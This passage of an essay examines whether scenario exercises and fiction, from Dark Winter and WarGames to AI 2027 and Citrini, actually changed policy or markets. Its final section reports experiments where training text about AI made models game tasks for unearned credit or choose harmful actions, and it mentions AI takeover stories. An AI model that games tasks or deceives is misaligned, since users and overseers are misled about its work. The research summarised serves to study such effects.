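Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes of the exercise after 11 September and asked for a briefing. Pitt Med reports that O'Toole and others briefed him that month and that "new vaccine was ordered within the week". The magazine had an interest in making its own professor look influential, and the timing is less clear than its account suggests. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses before the exercise, with the first deliveries due in 2004. The government contracted for another 155 million doses at the end of November 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people.

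We can therefore be fairly confident that Dark Winter reached the people who made the decision, and that the United States then built a large stockpile. It is much less certain that they would have decided differently without the exercise, since the anthrax letters alone might have been enough. The stockpile has since been useful against a disease nobody in the exercise was discussing. In 2022, American health authorities used a newer smallpox vaccine, developed for emergencies like the one in the exercise, against mpox, which is related to smallpox.

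The other policy that followed was harder to defend. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. According to Scientific American, the plan was meant to reach 10.5 million people in phases and was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had referred to Dark Winter several times.

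The transmission rate mattered a great deal to this decision because vaccinating people, unlike storing vaccine, could harm them. According to the script, as many as 1 in 5,000 people might have a serious, possibly lethal reaction to the vaccine. At that rate, vaccinating 10.5 million people would seriously harm about 2,100 of them, even if no attack ever came. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers, of whom eight would be expected to have such a reaction, and to vaccinate contacts if an outbreak began.

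Jerome Hauer came to a similar conclusion, even though he had played the head of the emergency management agency in Dark Winter. In *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, Scahill quotes him on the push by Cheney and his chief of staff for mass vaccination. Hauer thought the risks of vaccinating the whole country were greater than the threat, and that the focus on smallpox made people "lose perspective" on other planning.

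Health workers weren't persuaded either. The Institute of Medicine found that they weighed the vaccine's known and considerable risk against an unknown benefit, since nobody had smallpox. The campaign ended in June 2003 after only 38,257 civilian health workers had been vaccinated, close to the number Lane had recommended.

Some specialists still thought officials were too relaxed. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004) argued in *Rethinking Smallpox* that policymakers had not adequately considered a competent attack, perhaps with an engineered virus. The historical rates could be a poor guide to such a virus, but an attack using one would be a different scenario with its own assumptions to test.

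### Reagan at the movies

Ronald Reagan watched two films about nuclear war in 1983, and people often credit both with changing American policy.

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war, which officers mistake for a real Soviet attack. The writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about insecure military computers since the 1960s. Something similar had happened in November 1979, when live American warning systems showed a training scenario of a Soviet attack as a real one, and fighter planes took off before officers worked out what was wrong.

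In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Reagan saw the film *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983 and soon afterwards asked General John Vessey, his chief military adviser, whether its plot could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The directive is documented, but the evidence that the film led to it is mainly people's memories of the conversation and the order of events. Officials at the National Security Agency also had their own reasons for wanting the directive.

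The film's effect on Congress is better documented. In a 1984 report on the bill that became the first federal computer crime law, a House committee mentioned *WarGames* and called its depiction of automatic dialling realistic. But the legislators also had a real example. In the summer of 1983, the press had reported that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

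The second film, *The Day After*, showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Reagan saw it on 10 October 1983, about six weeks before ABC broadcast it, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The entry is excellent evidence of how he felt but weaker evidence that the film changed his policy, because he went on to write that the country must have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, and he had believed both for years.

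Montgomery and Nelson, drawing on the historian Beth Fischer, say that a Pentagon briefing on the nuclear war plan made Reagan more sensitive to the danger and that the film strengthened the effect. Reagan's diary records such a briefing on 18 November, after he had seen the film, so that briefing could not have prepared him for it, though a nuclear war exercise he sat through in 1982 might have. Montgomery and Nelson add that Reagan was already inclined to expect a nuclear Armageddon because of how he read the Bible.

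Reagan took a softer tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. But he had already proposed eliminating American and Soviet missiles of this kind in 1981. Nicholas Meyer, the director of *The Day After*, has denied a popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with helping to bring about the treaty.

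About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled people by telephone shortly before and after it. They found almost no change in opinions about defence policy, and called their 1986 article "the unexpected results of a televised drama". Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast, found more effects, but these were more on people's worries about nuclear war than on the policies they supported.

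The surveys may have missed some of the effect. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so the people interviewed beforehand already knew roughly what it would show. Most viewers had known for decades that a nuclear war would be terrible. The film gave them no new reason to choose between the two main proposals for avoiding one, building more weapons and freezing the number.

Montgomery and Nelson also report that President Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus, even though its premise was biologically implausible. A president can act on a story that leaves most of the public's opinions unchanged, so it matters a lot whether advisers check that the story's mechanism could work, as Vessey did, before writing policy.

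### AI 2027, Citrini and Europe 2031

Recent stories about AI have reached powerful readers much faster. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* mentions that Vice President J. D. Vance says he has read AI 2027. He said so in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, about seven weeks after the scenario appeared. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He also said he hoped the pope would provide moral leadership on AI.

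That is good evidence that the scenario reached him, but there is no public evidence that he or the administration made any decision because of it. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In the scenario the race kills everyone, so most readers would not conclude from it that the country should try to win.

Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a report from June 2028 on how AI caused an economic crisis. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies whose sales have fallen cut more jobs and buy more AI. Unemployment passes 10%, and share prices fall by more than a third. Citrini described it as a scenario, not a prediction.

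The next day the main American share index fell by about 1%, and some companies named in the story, including American Express and DoorDash, fell much further. Gizmodo says the story caused stocks to dip. It may well have, but President Trump had also announced new tariffs over the weekend. IBM had its worst day in years after the AI company Anthropic promoted a tool for updating old business software, which IBM gets paid to do. An economist would separate these causes by comparing the companies in the story with similar companies it didn't mention, because the overall fall in the market can't show which cause was responsible.

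Even if the story clearly caused a fall in share prices, that would be little evidence that the story was right. Suppose the events in the story would reduce a company's value by 60%. If investors raise their probability for those events by 10 percentage points, the shares should fall by 6%. But the shares could also fall by 6% because traders expected other traders to panic, even if nobody believed the story.

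Europe 2031, also from 2026, is a warning about a continent that fails to build its own AI. Its eight authors describe themselves as AI researchers, think-tankers and investors. The main character, Caroline, tries and fails to make European leaders act in time. By the end, hackers with AI tools are overwhelming Europe's defences, the United States and China control the technology, and Caroline has quit her job. Gizmodo cites a report in the *Guardian* that members of the European Parliament had read the story and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. But politicians were already discussing European dependence on American technology, and the report mentions no law or budget that changed.

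The Gizmodo writer has also published a book of hypothetical scenarios. He told readers not to base decisions on it, but they still asked him for advice. He thinks writers of such scenarios start from an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, inventing only the steps they need. "Stories are lies first and foremost", he concludes, though he allows that they can help people think through something they discuss without much reflection.

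He is right that a disclaimer doesn't stop people from treating a scenario as a prediction, and Kokotajlo has had this problem too. But not all writers work backwards from an ending, and Kokotajlo's team didn't. A story that starts from its ending could still describe a real route to it, just as an engineer starts an attack tree from the attacker's goal. It matters more whether each step would follow from the last, and an article about the genre can't show that.

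Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that governments lose sight of where power lies now if they build rules around "a future fantasy". Farrell's complaint about crowding out is similar. This criticism would be easier to assess if somebody compared how much time legislators spent on present harms before and after a story like AI 2027 became popular.

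### Ninety percent surprise attacks

RAND's 1960 scenarios, 90% of which involved surprise attacks, are an older example of what readers and writers can neglect. Montgomery and Nelson take the figure from *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy*, a 1989 paper by the cognitive scientist Kanwisher in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. She used it to argue that planners had emphasised the most extreme scenarios too much over less dramatic but more likely ones.

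The figure reflects what analysts wrote about, not what they thought was likely. RAND had a decent reason to study surprise attacks so often, because an enemy would have little to gain from an attack that American bombers and missiles could survive. Similarly, a building inspector may spend most of her time on fire safety, although fires are rare.

But Kanwisher's point about accidental war holds even if nobody at RAND misjudged the odds. Someone who mostly studies surprise attacks will mostly see the benefit of missiles that can fire at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faster launch system lowers the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but raises the yearly chance of an accidental war from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. The total risk rises from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If nine in ten scenarios are about surprise attacks, the system will still look like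 an improvement in most exercises.

Montgomery and Nelson advise officials who commission scenarios to ask for a varied set that includes commonplace futures, to avoid fixing on any one of them, and to be suspicious of scenarios that work mainly through fear. If an idea comes from a film or novel, they think officials should say so and put the idea into a specific scenario that people can examine. They also recommend that experts write the scenarios and track existing threats as well as imagined ones.

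They also want each story to be a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids heroic assumptions about technology and organisations. For example, an army that wants a new AI weapon must first test and buy it, and both take years. But a story also has to be new enough to teach somebody something.

This advice would have helped with Europe 2031 and Citrini, since each described a single emotional future. It would have helped less with Dark Winter, which experts designed. Montgomery and Nelson praise it for its general lessons but don't discuss its transmission rate. Their list should therefore include a rule to vary every important number and see which recommendations still hold. The rule against heroic assumptions can also exclude too much. In 2020, when Montgomery and Nelson were writing, many reviewers would have rejected a story in which hundreds of millions of people talked to a chatbot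 every week by 2025.

### Stories that change their own odds

A warning is self-defeating if people believe it and prevent what it describes. The author usually wants this, but it makes the warning hard to assess afterwards. In the power-cut example, the utility reads Marta's story and hires the second operator from the earlier calculation. The probability of a regional blackout over ten years falls from 0.003 to 0.0006. The chance of ten years without a blackout is then 99.94%, compared with 99.7% if the second operator made no difference. The managers will almost certainly see no blackout in either case, so its absence can't help them judge the story or the precaution. They would learn more by counting the wrong commands the second operator refused to confirm.

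Nobody has attacked the United States with smallpox since 2001. Supporters of the stockpile might credit deterrence, while critics might argue that the threat was always tiny.

A self-fulfilling story makes its own events more likely. Citrini's story could do this if readers sold shares and companies short of money then cut jobs. A film could do it if people who build technology like what they see. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alluded to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant, when his company introduced a talking version of ChatGPT. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds it difficult to see how anyone could treat *Her*, let alone *The Terminator*, as a goal.

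Stories may also affect language models themselves, because companies train them on enormous amounts of text, including stories about AI. Finn states flatly that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this directly by training models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, without including any examples of it doing so. When they later addressed the model as that chatbot, it often answered in German.

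In a 2025 experiment closer to the worry, Anthropic researchers wrote documents claiming that Claude, the company's model, often games its tasks to get credit without doing the work, and others claiming that it never does. Models trained on the first set gamed their tasks more. Further training with companies' usual methods removed the most severe behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AIs that misbehave made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. Adding documents about AIs that behave well had a bigger effect, reducing harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

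These experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but not that any particular story has done so. The researchers added large numbers of documents written for the purpose, whereas a story of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) is about one part in 300 million of a training set of 15 trillion. Copies and discussions of a famous story raise that share, but it stays small. The results also suggest that companies could add better examples to the training data instead of asking people to stop writing warnings. According to Finn, Anthropic has begun training some models on stories in which AI assistants give sound advice on difficult ethical questions.

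Kokotajlo answered both worries when jasmi.news raised them. He thinks it would be silly for a company to build an AI whose loyalty depended on whether it had read stories about AIs taking over. He compares it to a rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board the rocket even then. This is a good answer about trust, since a company that had to hide AI 2027 from its model would still have little reason to think the model safe. But the stories might still do harm by making a model slightly more likely to cheat or deceive, which would matter to its users well before any takeover.

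He takes the effect on people more seriously, and says it keeps him up at night a bit. AI companies might cite AI 2027 to investors to raise money and go faster, or use the story's Chinese rival to justify cutting corners on safety. He responds that the companies would find other reasons without the story, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He would feel silly telling people that a bus was going towards a cliff but they mustn't mention it in case the driver accelerated.

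The two defences conflict slightly, because they require the story to influence everyone except the companies. Both can hold if the companies had already made up their minds and the public hadn't. Politicians are a harder case. Vance had read the story, and when Douthat asked him about a pause, he raised the same worry about China that Kokotajlo expects companies to use, though he may well have held it before reading AI 2027.
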